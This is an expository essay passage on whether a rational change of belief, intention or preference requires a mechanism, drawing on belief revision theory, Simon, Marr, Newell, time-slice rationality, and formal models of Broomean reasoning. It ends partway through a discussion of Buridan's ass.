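# Whether a change of mind can be rational without a mechanism that produces it

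## What does a theory of changing one's mind have to explain?

A change of mind is a change in what an agent believes, plans or wants. The agent may be a person, a company, or a computer program that stores information and acts on it. Philosophers, logicians, economists and computer scientists have built theories of when such a change is rational. In some theories, this depends on whether the agent's new state meets a norm, which is a condition on that state alone or on its relation to the old one. For instance, the new state may have to be consistent, as close as possible to the old state, or as valuable as possible. Other theories describe a mechanism, which is the step-by-step process that takes the agent from the old state to the new one.

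### Beliefs, credences, intentions and final goals

Lin, in *Belief Revision Theory*, separates belief from credence with two descriptions of a woman called Ann. If Ann believes that it will rain tomorrow, her attitude is all or nothing: she believes it or she does not. If she is 95% confident of rain, she has a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and she could just as well have had one of 50% or 50.17%. Changing a belief means taking it up or giving it up. Changing a credence means moving a number, and the usual rule for moving it is Bayes' theorem:

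new credence in H = (old credence in H × probability of the evidence if H is true) ÷ overall probability of the evidence

Suppose Ann's credence in rain is 0.3, and then she sees a red sky, which comes before 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. Her new credence is 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63.

An intention is a course of action that an agent has committed to. *Postulates for revising BDI structures* (Grant, Kraus and colleagues, 2010) describes a man in Paris who intends to take a taxi to the airport, eat a good meal there and fly to London to see a colleague. The colleague calls to say that she is no longer in London. He stops believing that she is there, and he also drops his desire to go and his intentions to fly and to eat at the airport. He is still hungry, so he decides to eat at home. He gives up the original plan because nobody can sensibly keep intending to do what they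 believe is impossible or pointless.

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. In *The Knowledge Level* (1981), the computer scientist Allen Newell comes close to this idea when he allows an agent to prefer one state of affairs to another without any higher goal that the preferred state would serve. A change of final goal is harder to assess than a change of plan, because we usually judge a plan by whether it serves the agent's goals, and here the goals themselves change.

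### A parcel that does not arrive

Take an agent with two beliefs. She believes p, that a parcel went out on Monday, and she believes "if p then q", that if it went out on Monday it will be here by Thursday. So she also believes q, that it will be here by Thursday. Thursday passes and there is no parcel: q is false. Her two old beliefs together entail q, so she cannot keep both and accept the news. With only p and q in play, three consistent sets of beliefs are open to her:

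- She keeps p and gives up the conditional. The parcel left on Monday and the post is slower than she thought.
- She keeps the conditional and gives up p. It then follows that the parcel did not leave on Monday.
- She gives up both and waits to find out more.

Logic alone doesn't determine which belief to give up when beliefs conflict. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, illustrates this with a database of four entries: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. The bird turns out to be black, so at least one entry has to go. If the generalisation about swans goes, it could still be replaced by the weaker claim that all European swans except the one in the trap are white, or the even weaker claim that all European swans except some of the Swedish ones are white. Gärdenfors concludes that the choice needs something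 from outside logic, such as a view about which beliefs matter more.

Suppose the woman has such a view, and trusts the post more than she trusts the sender. Then she should keep the conditional and give up p, but that doesn't settle how she gets there. With two beliefs she can easily see the clash, but with ten thousand she would need some way of finding the ones that jointly led her to expect the parcel. She might keep a record of what each belief rests on and trace the false prediction back to its sources, delete beliefs from the oldest onwards until the contradiction disappears, or toss a coin to decide whether to give up p or the conditional. Any of these methods could leave her with the same beliefs.

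### Three senses of "mechanism"

Writers on rational change use the word "mechanism", and neighbouring words such as "method" and "construction", for three different things.

A construction is a mathematical definition of the new state in terms of the old. One construction takes every largest part of the old beliefs that is consistent with the news, selects the best of these parts by some ranking, keeps whatever the selected parts have in common, then adds the news and everything that follows from it. Given the ranking, this definition picks out one new state, but it may be impossible to carry out. Gärdenfors warns that the constructions in his field are "not presented as pure algorithms". In AGM theory, the standard theory of belief revision since 1985, the old state is a belief set, a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. Such sets are usually infinite, as Almeida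 and Casals (2026) point out in *From Doyle to AGM*, so an agent with limited resources cannot use the theory without modifying it.

An algorithm is a finite series of steps that a machine or a patient person could run, and it needs a finite input. One candidate is a belief base, a set of explicitly held sentences without all their consequences. Which sentences an agent stores can then affect what she gives up. The woman with the parcel stores p and "if p then q". Her neighbour stores p and q. A conditional in the logician's sense is false only when its first part is true and its second part false, so q entails "if p then q", and the two women's bases have the same consequences. Now both learn that q is false. An algorithm that deletes stored sentences only when it must will remove q from the neighbour's base and keep p, but the first woman still has to choose between p and the conditional.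 A construction defined on belief sets, which include all consequences, gives both women the same result because their belief sets are identical.

The causal process is what actually happens in a particular agent at the time. It may be the faithful execution of an algorithm in a computer, while in a person it may include habit, mood, fatigue or a wish for the sender to be honest. It need not amount to a tidy algorithm.

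One can easily claim too much from a result about only one of these. The central theorems of belief revision are representation theorems, which prove that the operations meeting certain postulates are exactly those that a certain construction yields. Both the postulates and the construction are mathematical. A programmer can learn from the theorem that the postulates describe something definite, but she still has to find a procedure, and a psychologist learns nothing from it about what people do.

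Grant and colleagues open their paper with a similar contrast. A theorist can take a constructive approach and define algorithms for revising a belief state, take an axiomatic approach and define conditions for revisions to satisfy, or link the two by stating axioms and then giving procedures that implement them faithfully. By "constructive" they mean algorithmic, whereas a construction in Gärdenfors's sense is more general, so a field can link its postulates to constructions without linking them to procedures. Grant and colleagues assume an "oracle" that revises beliefs in a single unit of time instead of giving a procedure for it, so that they can study how much computation it takes to revise everything else.

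### Simon, Marr and Newell

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had drawn the distinction for human choice nearly a decade before AGM theory. Simon (1976), in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, calls behaviour substantively rational when it is appropriate for achieving given goals under given conditions, and procedurally rational when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation. His example is the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. Given the prices and requirements, he writes, there is one substantively rational answer, however anybody arrives at it. The procedural question is how to find that answer and how much computation it takes.

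Simon applies this to credences too. He describes Bayes' theorem as an algorithm for revising probabilities, and the description fits a case as simple as Ann's red sky, where the norm and the calculation that satisfies it are almost the same. The causal process in people is different. Simon reports experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which subjects' estimates did not vary with the reliability of the new evidence and seemed unaffected by the prior probabilities. He also cites a review by Ward Edwards of experiments in which people moved their estimates much less than the theorem requires. The subjects could have done the arithmetic, so its difficulty cannot be the whole explanation.

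Simon defines substantive rationality relative to the goals an agent already has, so his definition provides no standard for judging a change in the agent's final goals.

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguishes three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information, using a supermarket cash register as an example. The top level is the computational theory, which explains what the machine computes and why. The register adds because addition fits what shoppers and shops expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level consists of a way of representing numbers and an algorithm, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware,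 which can take many forms. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the register, and two engineers once built a noughts-and-crosses machine out of a wooden construction toy.

Marr had distinguished four levels in an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), with a separate level for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms. "Mechanism" there is close to the causal sense of the word and far from the mathematical one.

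Marr's four expectations do not quite define addition uniquely, though he states that they do. A shop that combined two prices by cubing each, adding the cubes and taking the cube root would also meet all four, yet it would charge about £1.26 for two items at £1 each. Ruling this out takes a further condition, for example that any number of one-penny items costs that number of pennies. The norms of belief revision also narrow down the acceptable changes without singling one out, but they have no such easy repair. Part of what is missing therefore belongs to Marr's top level, the "what", before any question of "how" comes up.

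Marr thought the top level was the most important for understanding, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone. But he did not think that level was enough. The computer scientist Terry Winograd had criticised Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar because nobody could make it run on a computer. Marr replied that stating the theory and finding algorithms for it are different tasks, and that "both tasks have to be done".

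Newell reached a comparable view in artificial intelligence. He placed a "knowledge level" above the level at which a computer manipulates symbols. At the knowledge level, an observer describes an agent only by its knowledge, its goals and the actions open to it. The one law of behaviour at this level is the principle of rationality, which holds that an agent will select an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. Newell says explicitly that the principle specifies no mechanism. The principle is also a law for predicting behaviour, whereas the postulates of belief revision are standards for assessing it. Even so, Almeida and Casals credit Newell's paper with great influence on the study of belief revision at a level independent of how a machine stores its beliefs.

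Newell also recognised that the knowledge level has limits. In a story he cites, a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open, when one hides a tiger and the other a beautiful rival. An observer who knew everything she knew and wanted still couldn't tell which door she chose. Newell calls this "radical incompleteness". Whole ranges of behaviour can be described only at the level of symbols, so an account of an intelligent system needs both levels.

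Newell's agent is further limited as a model of changing one's mind because it keeps everything it knows, so it can learn but never retract. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich accounts for change by distinguishing systems whose knowledge-level description changes over time from systems that only become more efficient. By this distinction, a program whose mechanism changes only so that it finds the same answers faster has not changed its mind.

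### Three questions about norms and mechanisms

The question of whether a change of mind can be rational without a mechanism combines at least three questions, and someone could answer yes to one and no to another.

A theory of changing one's mind has to explain whether anyone can judge a change rational without knowing its cause. An observer who sees only the woman's beliefs before and after the missing parcel cannot tell whether she traced her reasons or tossed a coin. Gärdenfors describes two schools that differ on how much of a belief's background counts. Under the foundations theory, an agent should keep track of its justifications and drop any belief that has lost them. Under the coherence theory, a belief's origin does not matter, only how it fits with the agent's other beliefs. Even the foundations theory does not cover what causes a belief, since someone can have a good justification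 for a belief and still hold it out of wishful thinking.

Lin describes a case in which the past does seem to matter. Many theories include a condition called Preservation, under which an agent keeps all of its beliefs when new information is compatible with them. In Lin's case, someone believes A, learns B, which is no evidence against A, and somehow switches to believing not-A. She remembers this lapse. She then learns C, which conflicts with none of her beliefs. To satisfy Preservation now, she must keep believing not-A. Yet Lin argues that if Preservation is a good standard, she should believe A, B and C, as if she had never slipped. Comparing only her latest two states therefore gives the wrong verdict. The case adds a history of earlier states, but not a full account of what caused each change.

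A separate question is whether a norm binds an agent that has no means of meeting it. Simon's example is the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest tour of a list of cities. A shortest tour always exists, but with 20 cities there are about 60 million billion tours to compare, and Simon saw no point in prescribing a solution that no procedure can find with an acceptable amount of computing. Better algorithms can now find the shortest tour for much longer lists of cities. This rather supports Simon's view, because it now makes sense to prescribe the shortest tour in cases where it previously didn't.

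Advice that nobody can follow may still be a correct standard of assessment, however, and most belief revision theorists make claims only about perfect rationality in idealised agents. Lin thinks they must eventually explain what the ideal implies for ordinary believers. He also mentions an alternative from the philosopher Isaac Levi, on which a belief set represents what an agent's beliefs commit it to, whether or not the agent has worked it out. On that reading, a norm can apply to people who lack the means to satisfy it.

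The remaining practical question is whether a norm alone is enough to build an agent. After the Second World War, large American corporations invited young economists to spend a month or more in their offices. Simon recounts that the economists found businessmen needed a way to measure what a further dollar of advertising or research would bring in, not advice to set marginal cost equal to marginal revenue. That norm helped only as far as someone could devise procedures for measuring this. In 2026, Almeida and Casals find much the same gap in belief revision. AGM theory requires an agent to have preferences among its beliefs, but it offers limited guidance on how to obtain those preferences from users, data or experts, and little on data structures or algorithms.

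People who build a revision algorithm without a norm also have a problem. As Gärdenfors observes, nobody can tell whether the algorithm has succeeded until they have decided what an appropriate revision is. Marr made the same complaint about early artificial intelligence researchers, who treated a program that performed a task as a theory of the task, and often could find out whether it would handle a particular case only by running it.

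## Is a change rational if the right state is reached by the wrong route?

Last week a man read a notice on the door of his local pharmacy and came to believe that it is now closed on Sundays. Out of long habit he also believes that it is open on Sundays, and he has never compared the two beliefs. On Saturday he hits his head on a low beam, and the blow erases the habitual belief but changes nothing else in his mind. His beliefs about the pharmacy are now consistent and true, and the notice, which he remembers, supports them.

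His twin brother starts with the same two beliefs. On Saturday he realizes that they conflict, reflects that the notice is more recent than his last Sunday visit, and gives up the older belief.

A norm on states cannot distinguish between the brothers, since they end up with the same beliefs about the pharmacy and the same evidence for them. The norm of minimal change, on which a revision should alter no more of the old state than it has to, cannot distinguish between them either, because each brother lost one belief and no smaller loss would have removed the contradiction. The brothers differ only in how they reached the new state. The twin gave up his belief for a reason, while the injured man lost his to a blow that, at a slightly different angle, might have removed the true belief instead.

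### Reasons for holding a belief and reasons for dropping it

Philosophers distinguish between having good reason for a belief and holding the belief for that reason. A juror may have heard conclusive evidence that the defendant is guilty, yet believe he is guilty only because she dislikes his face. Her belief has propositional justification because her evidence supports it, but it lacks doxastic justification because she does not base it on that evidence. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the basing relation.

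The injured man's case differs from the juror's because his surviving belief rests on the notice, just as his brother's does. If anything went wrong, it was in how he lost the other belief, and a belief he no longer holds has no basis. Anyone who wants to judge the brothers differently therefore has to extend the idea of basing from holding beliefs to giving them up, which means assessing the change itself.

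Niko Kolodny defended standards for changes of mind in "Why Be Rational?" (2005) and "State or Process Requirements?" (2007). He distinguished state requirements, which require someone to be a certain way at a given time, from process requirements, which concern "how, going forward, one is to form, retain or revise one's attitudes". Fink (2011), in *Are There Process-Requirements of Rationality?*, finds two arguments for process requirements in these papers. The first is that people ordinarily count as rational for how they respond to their situation as well as for the condition they are in. The second is that requirements of rationality should be able to advise someone who is deliberating, who needs to know what to do. Kolodny was even inclined to think that all requirements of rationality govern processes.

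By this standard the twin did what rationality required of him. It is less clear that the injured man violated a requirement. Fink points out that people can satisfy a requirement, violate it or avoid it. For example, a driver can avoid the British rule about keeping left by going to France. Similarly, the blow removed the contradiction that made a revision necessary, so the requirement stopped applying to the injured man before he had met it. His change therefore seems neither rational nor irrational, whatever one thinks of the state it left him in.

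Process requirements are hard to formulate, however. John Broome complained that Kolodny's own examples mention only states. One is the requirement to believe something if you believe there is conclusive evidence for it. As Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019) explain in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, Broome treats rationality as coherence among states and reasoning as a process that may produce it.

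Fink argues that process requirements cannot exist. Suppose rationality requires you to form an intention to visit Bratislava. You cannot form an intention you already have, and Fink assumes that rationality never requires the impossible, so the requirement applies only while you lack the intention. But he argues that you are violating the requirement as long as you lack the intention, and once you have the intention, the requirement no longer applies. You can therefore never satisfy the requirement, so it is not a requirement of rationality.

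The weak step in Fink's argument is the claim that you are in violation until you have finished. Someone who is ordered on Monday to drive to New York by Friday has not disobeyed if she is still on the road on Wednesday. She obeys by arriving in time, even though the order lapses when she arrives. The argument also doesn't apply to prohibitions, since anyone who never drops a belief without a reason satisfies a ban on doing so the whole time. Fink later argued for process requirements on the grounds that people deserve credit for a process that will eventually lead them to satisfy a requirement. *An Analysis of Fink's Argument in Favour of Normative Process-Requirements* counters that state requirements alone can assign the right amount of credit.

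### Time-slice rationality

Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) that what someone ought to believe at a time depends only on her mental state at that time. Her past beliefs matter only through the traces they have left, such as memories. When we assess her rationality, her relation to her earlier self is much like her relation to another person.

Hedden supports this with a thought experiment about a teletransporter. The machine scans a woman in New York, vaporises her body and creates one exact duplicate in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one of them, both or neither. But we can work out what the duplicate in Los Angeles ought to believe from her evidence alone, without settling that disagreement.

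He also uses Frank Arntzenius's case of a traveller to Shangri La. A fair coin decides whether she goes by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by the sea, the guardians will replace her memory of the trip with a memory of the mountains when she arrives. The coin sends her by the mountains, and on the way she is certain of her route. Once she arrives, she would have the same memory whichever way she had come, so her credence that she came by the mountains should fall to 0.5. But she has learned nothing new about her route, so Conditionalization, the rule that a new credence should equal the old credence given the evidence just learned, would require her to stay certain. Hedden finds the same problem in ordinary forgetting, since nobody should stay certain of what they had for breakfast years after the memory has gone.

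The injured man's situation supports Hedden on this point. On Sunday morning he has the same evidence as his brother, and he should believe the same thing about the pharmacy. It would be absurd to tell him to restore his old belief so that he could give it up properly.

But Hedden's arguments count against process requirements and also against any fundamental norm on the relation between an old state and a new one. Such norms include Conditionalization and, by the same reasoning, minimal change. A defender of minimal change therefore cannot use these arguments to show that mechanisms are irrelevant without giving up minimal change as well.

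The best-known argument for such a norm involves bets. Suppose your credence in E is 0.5 and your credence in H given E is 0.75, but your credence in H would become 0.65 if you learned E, which violates Conditionalization. A bookmaker offers you bets 1 and 2 now, and bet 3 only if you learn E.

| Outcome | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and H are both true | +$25 | +$5 | −$35 | −$5 |
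| E is true, H is false | −$75 | +$5 | +$65 | −$5 |
| E is false | $0 | −$5 | no bet | −$5 |

Each bet has an expected value of zero given your credences when it is offered, so an extra cent is enough to make you accept. After accepting them all, you lose about $5 whatever happens. Hedden compares your earlier and later selves to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each do what is best by their own preferences but end up with a result both like less than mutual cooperation. Nobody calls the pair irrational. He argues that calling the two selves irrational because they belong to one person assumes what the bets were supposed to prove.

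This reply leaves Hedden to explain what is wrong with people who change their minds constantly. His example is Fickle Frank, a physicist who adopts a different interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new. Hedden argues that a given body of evidence supports only one set of attitudes, so Frank cannot be right to hold all these views in turn. In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Doody explains differently why some sequences of decisions look foolish, such as paying a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and another nickel to swap back. He suggests that people want to tell flattering but plausible stories about themselves, and that such a sequence exposes something they could have hidden.

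### Reasoning that takes time

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, doubts that Hedden can explain what is wrong with Frank. If Frank's evidence consists of his beliefs, it changes whenever they do. If it consists of his knowledge, he may lose some of it as his beliefs fluctuate. If it consists only of what he currently perceives, it is too limited to support any interpretation of quantum mechanics.

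Podgorski mainly objects that Hedden could be right about what people ought to believe at each moment and still have left something out. He compares Hedden's argument with Zeno's paradox of the arrow, in which an arrow never moves because at each instant it occupies only its own space. Motion happens over an interval, so nobody can disobey the command "Don't move!" at a single instant. Reasoning also happens over an interval.

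He does not defend Conditionalization, because a suitable series of lightning strikes could rearrange someone's credences exactly as it requires. In his view, norms over time govern causal processes such as reasoning. To show what norms that ignore these processes would miss, he describes a woman who gains some evidence, reasons from it and forms a belief. In another world, lightning strikes someone halfway through the same reasoning, and she forgets the evidence and stops. Elsewhere in that world, lightning gives a second person the evidence and puts her brain into the halfway state, and she goes on to form the belief. The first person's momentary states before the strike, followed by the second person's after it, form the same sequence as the uninterrupted woman's. But nobody in the second world has formed a belief in response to her evidence.

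Hedden can say that the second person ends up with a belief she ought to have but does not hold it for the right reasons. He treats doxastic justification, which he defines partly in terms of what one ought to believe, as a further question. However, if basing a belief on evidence is even partly a causal matter, a snapshot of her mind will not show whether she has done it. The time-slice account then covers which beliefs she ought to have, but whether she holds them for the right reasons depends on something that extends over time.

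Other philosophers reach similar conclusions without relying on the lightning example. Hlobil (2015), in *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, argues that there are norms over time because there are norms for reasoning. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends at least one such norm, which requires people to fill in the details of their partial plans. Someone who intends in January to spend the summer abroad but never decides where may have consistent intentions every day until it is too late to book, yet still violate this norm.

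### Levi on commitment and performance

Isaac Levi also sets the psychological route aside, by treating beliefs as commitments. Hinzen explains in *The mind we do not change* that people can fail to live up to such a commitment without cancelling it, just as a broken promise is still a promise. Levi accepts that poor memory, stress and limited ability to calculate will always make people fall short, but he refuses to lower the standard. He argues that however much we weakened the principles, some situations would still be too complex and stressful for people to apply them, and we would keep weakening them until nothing interesting was left.

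According to Levi, an agent who wants to change her commitments needs inquiry, which has to justify the change as a decision, partly by the informational value of the result. If she instead falls short of the commitments she already has, she needs therapy, training or a prosthetic device.

In these terms, the injured man has not made a justified change of mind, whether he was committed to one of the beliefs or to both. If he had committed himself to Sunday closing when he read the notice, and had merely failed to shake off an old habit, the blow cured him of the habit by luck and changed none of his commitments. If he was committed to both beliefs, the blow alone did not release him from either, just as a man who forgets a promise after an accident has not kept it. He would still need a justification for giving up one belief and keeping the other.

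Hinzen objects that this leaves human thought unexplained. He believes scientists can study the mind's structure without measuring it against a norm, and cites evidence that five-month-old infants do not readily apply to people the physical principles they apply to objects. Levi could reply that he never meant to explain how people think. But his own distinction gives the objection some force, because choosing a therapy that works requires knowledge of the mechanism that has failed.

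### Harman on implication and inference

The twin knew which belief to give up because he knew which evidence was newer. He could learn from logic only that the two beliefs could not both be true. Gilbert Harman (1984) draws the general lesson from cases like this that reasoning removes beliefs as well as adding them, and that the patterns logicians call rules of inference are not directly rules for revising beliefs.

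Logicians often state one such pattern, modus ponens, as an instruction to infer q from p and "if p then q". If the woman with the missing parcel had followed this instruction on Thursday night, she would have concluded that the parcel had come, even though she couldn't see it anywhere. Her premises did imply that conclusion, but the implication didn't settle whether she should accept it or reject a premise.

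Even when a person's beliefs don't conflict, their implications are a weak guide to what else to believe. Any belief p implies "p or q" for every q, and nobody has reason to form all of these beliefs. Harman therefore claims only, in *Change in View* (1986), that if a person's beliefs immediately imply P, this "can be a reason to believe P".

One could reply that Harman ties reasoning too closely to changes of belief. A mathematician who supposes a claim to refute it may use modus ponens at every step without believing the claim or anything she derives from it. In this case, the rules of logic do look like rules for taking steps. But when she reaches a contradiction, she still has to decide which of her assumptions to reject.

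Harman's point supports Kolodny to the extent that someone with inconsistent beliefs needs more guidance than a demand for consistency provides. But a requirement on states could provide that guidance without a procedure. The requirement to believe what her evidence supports may settle which belief she should give up.

### Norms that evaluate and norms that guide

A norm can be used to evaluate an agent or a state, or to guide an agent in deciding what to do. Some of the disagreement between Kolodny and Hedden disappears once these uses are separated. Kolodny wants requirements that can serve as advice, whereas Hedden is concerned first with which beliefs an agent ought to have. That question can have an answer even if the agent has no idea how to reach it.

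The distinction between guidance and evaluation does not match the one between states and processes, however. A passenger can guide a taxi driver by giving an address without listing the turns, and a demand for consistent beliefs, which concerns a state, can guide someone in the same way. The advice to respond properly to one's evidence concerns a process, but it is little help to someone who does not know how. Podgorski's lightning case concerns only evaluation, because nobody can use a norm for guidance during a lightning strike.

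We can also evaluate a route without describing what happens in the agent's mind. Lin lists strategies among the things that a belief revision theory might assess. A strategy determines how to change one's beliefs after any relevant sequence of information. The twin's strategy was to trust the newer evidence, and it would have served him equally well if the pharmacy had been closed on Sundays for years and the notice had announced that it would now open. The beam, by contrast, would have removed the same belief whatever the notice said.

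Philosophers still dispute whether good reasoning is good only because of the states it tends to produce. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden (2016) finds Podgorski's cases unconvincing but allows that there may be requirements on reasoning, so long as they derive from requirements on states. A pattern of reasoning would then be rational only to the extent that it tends to help people meet those requirements. This is a good reply because it distinguishes between the brothers. The twin's way of reasoning, unlike a blow to the head, tends to make people's beliefs fit their evidence.

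The two accounts differ on another of Podgorski's examples. Minnie, a habitual liar, promises to come to his party. But she is superstitious and always keeps promises made on the thirteenth of the month, which is today. Podgorski knows all this, but forming a belief takes him a moment, and he knows he will forget the date just as the belief is complete. His remaining evidence will then suggest that she won't come. He argues that he should still form the belief that she will, because he is better informed now than he will be then. If the only point of reasoning were to produce beliefs that fit the evidence one has when holding them, he should apparently aim for the opposite belief. Hedden could answer that following one's present evidence usually leads to well-supported beliefs, but Podgorski knows that this time it won't. The example is contrived and depends on a tiny delay, but it gives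 some reason to think that the standards for reasoning do not all derive from the standards for mental states.

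## Can an agent reason its way to the state that rationality requires?

On John Broome's account, the twin who gave up his old belief about the pharmacy resolved the contradiction only partly by reasoning. He could reason from the notice to the conclusion that the pharmacy is closed on Sundays, but nobody can reason to the absence of a belief, so some other process must have removed the old one.

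Broome set out this account in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), where he complains that many writers on rationality seem to think they have "finished their job" once they have described what it requires. He suggests they must assume that anyone who knows a requirement can reason their way to satisfying it. Dietrich and colleagues find the same assumption in economics. Theories of rational choice include axioms for preferences, such as that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z, but economists rarely ask how people come to satisfy them. To test the assumption, Dietrich and colleagues turn Broome's account into a mathematical model and prove which kinds of requirement reasoning can satisfy.

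### Reasoning as Broome describes it

Broome takes reasoning to be a mental process in which a person starts from some of her attitudes and acquires a new one. McHugh and Way, in *Broome on Reasoning*, begin with his main example, in which someone says to herself that if it is raining the snow will melt, that it is raining, and so that the snow will melt. Her first two beliefs cause the third. Beliefs can cause other beliefs in many ways, so for the process to be reasoning she must also do it consciously and follow a rule that seems right to her. The rule may be a bad one, and she may be unable to state it.

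People can reason with intentions and preferences too. Dietrich and Staras (2022), in *Reasoning in attitudes*, give the example "Rather bike than walk. Rather walk than drive. So, rather bike than drive." The speaker forms a new preference by reasoning from the contents of her old ones. If she said "I prefer biking to walking" instead, she would be describing her preferences, and her reasoning would end in a belief about them.

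Broome rejects the common view that people can reason their way to an attitude only if they believe at some point that they ought to have it. A child can work out that the snow will melt without having any concept of belief.

Someone may be convinced that rationality requires a certain preference and still follow no rule that leads to it. She could try a general rule that takes her from "rationality requires me to have this attitude" to an intention to have it. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, see two obstacles. First, most requirements demand a particular attitude only if the person has, or lacks, certain others. Second, it is doubtful that anyone can produce a preference just by intending to have it.

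On Broome's account, a rule of reasoning can produce a new attitude but cannot remove an old one. It can also start only from attitudes the reasoner has, because she works on contents that she brings to mind, and an attitude she lacks gives her no content to work on. If she tells herself "I don't believe that it is raining", she is expressing a belief she has about her own mind.

### Constitutions, rules and requirements

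In the model, an agent's constitution C is the set of all the attitudes she has at a given time. Each attitude combines a content with a type, as in (it rains, belief) or (I swim, intention). A reasoning rule is a pair (P, c), where P is a set of premise attitudes and c is a conclusion attitude. Applying the rule to C gives

- C with c added, if the agent has every attitude in P
- C unchanged, if she lacks any of them.

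Suppose an agent intends to swim and believes that swimming requires undressing. By following a rule, she can reason from these two attitudes to an intention to undress. If she also believes that undressing requires finding a changing room, she can follow a similar rule to form the intention to find one.

All her rules together make up her reasoning system S. The closure of C under S is the smallest set of attitudes that contains C and to which no rule in S would add anything. It represents the constitution she would have after doing all the reasoning her rules allow. The closure may contain infinitely many attitudes, so nobody might be able to compute it.

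A theory of rationality is simply the set of constitutions that it counts as rational, and its requirements are the conditions that all of those constitutions meet. Three types matter most:

| Type of requirement | What it demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closedness | If you have all the attitudes in P, you also have c | If you prefer x to y and y to z, you prefer x to z |
| Consistency | You do not have all the attitudes in F together | You do not believe both p and not-p |
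| Completeness | You have at least one of the attitudes in U | You prefer x to y, prefer y to x, or are indifferent |

A reasoning system achieves a requirement if the agent satisfies it once she has finished reasoning, whatever attitudes she started with. Dietrich and colleagues also want reasoning to preserve consistency. They call a constitution consistent if adding attitudes, without removing any, could make it fully rational. A reasoning system preserves consistency if it never turns a consistent constitution into an inconsistent one.

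### What reasoning can achieve

Theorem 1 favors Broome's account because it shows that, for any theory of rationality, some reasoning system achieves all of the theory's closedness requirements and preserves consistency.

To prove this, take each closedness requirement ("if you have P, you have c") and add the matching rule (P, c) to the system. An agent who has applied all these rules meets every closedness requirement. Suppose she started with a consistent constitution, meaning that some fully rational constitution C* contains all her initial attitudes. C* already meets every closedness requirement, so the rules would add nothing to it. The closure of her constitution is the smallest set that contains her initial attitudes and to which the rules add nothing, so it lies inside C*. She could therefore still become fully rational by adding attitudes.

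The theorem is interesting because it demands that reasoning preserve consistency. Without that demand, an agent could meet every closedness requirement by adopting every possible attitude. But the theorem establishes only that a suitable system exists. The system in the proof has a separate rule for every requirement, which Dietrich and colleagues admit is unrealistic for anyone with limited cognitive skills. A person with fewer rules can often reach the same attitudes in more steps.

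According to Theorem 2, no reasoning system achieves any consistency requirement. Reasoning only adds attitudes, so a constitution that contains all the attitudes in the forbidden set F at the start still contains them all at the end.

Suppose a woman with a missing parcel believes both that it has arrived and that it hasn't. She can reason that the post is slow, that the sender lied, or that she ought to stop expecting the parcel, but each conclusion adds a belief without removing any.

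Theorem 2 shows a limit on what reasoning can repair, but if an agent starts with a consistent constitution, reasoning with the rules from Theorem 1 will never make it inconsistent. Contradictions can still arise when something other than reasoning, such as a look at an empty doormat, gives her a belief that conflicts with the rest. Theories of belief revision deal with such cases. AGM theory has an operation called contraction that removes beliefs, but it doesn't explain how a person could consciously carry it out.

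The proof does not depend on all the details of Broome's account. In *What Reasoning Might Be*, Valaris denies that reasoning is essentially rule-following, since he thinks it has to reflect the reasoner's own view of her evidence. Even if he is right, Theorem 2 would still hold for any kind of reasoning that only adds attitudes.

By Theorem 3, some reasoning system achieves all completeness requirements, each of which requires the agent to have at least one attitude from a set U. For each requirement, the agent can pick one attitude in U and follow a rule with no premises that always produces it. But no system that preserves consistency achieves a completeness requirement if every attitude in U is falsifiable, meaning that adding it would make some consistent constitution inconsistent. In any plausible theory, nearly all attitudes are falsifiable.

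Suppose someone prefers Athens to Lisbon and Lisbon to Rome, but has not compared Athens with Rome. If she follows the rule "always prefer Rome to Athens", her preferences will be complete but circular. The rule "always prefer Athens to Rome" would avoid this for her, but it would produce circular preferences in someone who prefers Rome to Lisbon and Lisbon to Athens.

The general proof works the same way. A system that achieves the requirement must do so even for an agent with no attitudes, so it must produce some attitude in U from nothing. It will then produce that attitude in every agent, including one whose other attitudes rule it out.

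### Buridan's ass

In the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands midway between two identical bales of hay, cannot decide between them and starves. It believes that it can go left, go right or starve. It is indifferent between the bales and prefers either to starving. Rationality seems to require that it intend to go to one of the bales, but not that it intend to go to either one in particular.

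This is a conditional completeness requirement, under which an agent who has all the attitudes in P must also have at least one in U. Dietrich and colleagues extend their result to such requirements in Theorem 4. Some reasoning system achieves all of these requirements, but no system that preserves consistency can achieve a requirement for which every attitude in U is falsifiable given P. An attitude is falsifiable given P if adding it would make some consistent constitution that includes P inconsistent.

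Broome thinks the ass can reason its way to an intention. One rule leads from its attitudes to the intention to go left, another leads from the same attitudes to the intention to go right, and the ass is free to choose which to apply. Dietrich and colleagues reply that nothing in his account stops it from applying both. It would then intend to go both ways at once, which may be as bad as having no intention, and it could not reason either intention away. An ass with only the "go left" rule would be safer, but it would still end up with conflicting intentions if it already intended to go right.

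A programmer could solve the problem by making the ass check that it has no intention before forming one. But the ass would then be reasoning from the absence of an intention, which Broome's account excludes. If the ass believes that it has no intention, it could reason from that belief instead, but then it would be reasoning about its own mind.

Dietrich and Staras return to the problem with a traveller who intends to visit Venice and believes that she must go by boat or by train and that both are equally good. They consider four ways in which she might form one intention but not both:

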